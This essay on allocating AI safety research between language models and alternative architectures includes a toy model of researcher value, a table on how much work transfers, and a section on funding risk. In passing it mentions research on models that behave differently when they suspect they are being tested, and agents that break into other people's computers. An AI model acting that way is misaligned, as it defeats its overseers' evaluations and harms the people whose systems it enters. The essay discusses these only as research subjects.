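Basic research can also be useful for systems that did not exist when it began. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues tested learning from human feedback in Atari games and on simulated robots. Five years later, OpenAI used a version of the method to train ChatGPT. A requirement that safety research help current products within 18 months might have excluded that work.

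Interpretability is a more disputed example. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field gave up too early on studying neurons directly. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because they had found neurons that seemed to do unrelated jobs, such as one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

Cammarata attributes much of the confusion to poor tools and an old design. In the last layer of the original image model, almost no neurons were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99% to 100% were easy to interpret, with the same training data and model size. He reports that most neurons in much larger language models are understandable too. He calls this a working hypothesis, and labeling a neuron is not yet enough to explain a model's decision. If he is right, however, the two teams lowered their ambitions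 just as the original goal was becoming more realistic, and work on image models helped show that it was.

The best argument against hedging is that some research is easier to do later. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says that even a year earlier, his team could not have studied how models behave when they identify a situation as a possible test, because the models weren't capable enough. He also harshly criticizes the years the field spent pursuing near-complete understanding, and says the method that worked was simply subtracting a model's internal activity on one prompt from its activity on another. Researchers who study brain-like AI today have no capable example to experiment on, so they may be making the same mistake.

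### A toy calculation

A simple model illustrates the tradeoff between these arguments. Its numbers are invented, although the division of researchers is close to the 2025 count. Suppose there is an 80% chance that language models will be the decisive kind of AI and a 20% chance that another kind will be. Suppose also that 950 researchers work on the safety of language models and 50 work on the safety of other kinds.

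Assume also that each doubling of a group adds the same amount of value, because the first researchers take the most promising problems. The value of a group of n researchers, weighted by the chance p that their subject matters, is then proportional to p × ln(n), and one more researcher adds about p/n:

language models: 0.8 ÷ 950 ≈ 0.00084

alternatives: 0.2 ÷ 50 = 0.004

An extra researcher adds 4.75 times as much value working on the neglected alternatives as on large language models. The two values become equal when each side's share of researchers matches its chances, which here means moving 150 people to the alternatives.

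Now suppose researchers could wait until an alternative appeared and still get half the value of the work. Starting today adds only the other half, so the advantage falls to about 2.4. The best number of people on alternatives falls from 200 to about 111, which is still more than twice the current 50.

Transfer between the two sides makes an even bigger difference. If a share s of every language model researcher's work also applies to the alternatives, the alternatives already have the equivalent of 50 + 950s researchers. Each new language model researcher also adds a little to both sides. The table shows how many times as much an extra researcher on alternatives is worth:

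| Share of language model work that transfers | Research must start now | Half the value can wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.75 | 2.38 |
| 5% | 2.17 | 1.15 |
| 10% | 1.41 | 0.76 |
| 20% | 0.83 | 0.45 |

A figure below 1 means the extra person should work on language models. With no option to wait, the figure falls below 1 once about 16% of the work transfers. If half the value can wait, 6% is enough. Transfer in the other direction matters much less, because 50 people can add little to the work of 950.

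The right share of safety research for alternatives to current language models depends on the alternative. Most current safety methods would work on a language model with more efficient attention, so it hardly needs a separate safety programme. Fewer would work on an agent that learned mainly by trial and error and never read human writing. Funding for hedging should go mostly to safety research on systems like this agent, even if they are less likely to appear.

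The right division depends as much on how likely alternatives to LLMs are to be decisive as on how much safety research transfers. If that probability were only 5%, an extra researcher would be equally valuable working on LLMs or on alternatives, even with no transfer. Someone who shares Christiano's timetable might well choose a figure that low for the next three years and a higher one for the next 20.

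The model leaves out other considerations. Fifty people spread over several ideas may be too few to run serious experiments. If so, adding one person would achieve little, and adding a whole team would be better. Safety research on a system nobody has built could also help somebody build it.

### Work that is useful either way

Some projects avoid much of the choice because they apply to both language models and other systems. In the toy model, a researcher whose work was fully useful for both would be worth 5.75 times as much as one whose work applied only to language models. If the work were half as useful for each, that researcher would still be worth 2.9 times as much.

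Tests of what AI systems can do in biology and the physical world are good candidates for safety research because they can be used on different kinds of system. A laboratory that measures whether AI helps people design a dangerous protein can test a specialised tool, a language model or an agent that combines them. Robot test stations can compare a vision-language-action model with a general-purpose model. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* describes work of this kind on cyber security, national security and autonomous systems. When the models change, testers can keep their equipment and much of their expertise, though they may have to replace the tasks.

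Security is also useful whichever design wins, since thieves can copy a world model's weights as easily as a language model's. Christiano told Patel that labs should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets. Otherwise a lab that found a dangerous fault might be unable to slow down, because a rival could steal the model and carry on.

A theory of learned goals would help researchers predict what a system will pursue after a given kind of training. These goals can differ from what the developers wanted, whether the system is a language model, a robot policy or an agent that learns from experience. The theory would be most valuable for the agent, which may have no human writing to learn from. Researchers can begin with small models of several kinds and check whether a prediction that works for one also works for the others.

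### Who should pay for the hedge?

The labs have commercial reasons to pay for language model safety, because customers and governments object when agents break into other people's computers. They have less reason to study the safety of systems they do not plan to build. Philanthropists and governments can therefore add more by funding safety research on those systems, along with independent checks on the labs.

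But their money may not be a reliable hedge. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Anthropic has since done so. According to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, the company has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven founders say they will give away 80% of theirs. Only part of this money will go to AI safety.

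If a rival technology made language models obsolete, the value of those shares could collapse just when research on the rival became urgent. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading labs are to lose around 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter thought a 10% chance was, if anything, too low. Another suggested that a crash might matter less because money would be worth less then, presumably because AI would be advancing more slowly. That reasoning holds if AI stalls, but not if another kind of AI causes the crash. Funders could reduce this risk by giving research groups several years of funding now, in cash rather than promised shares.
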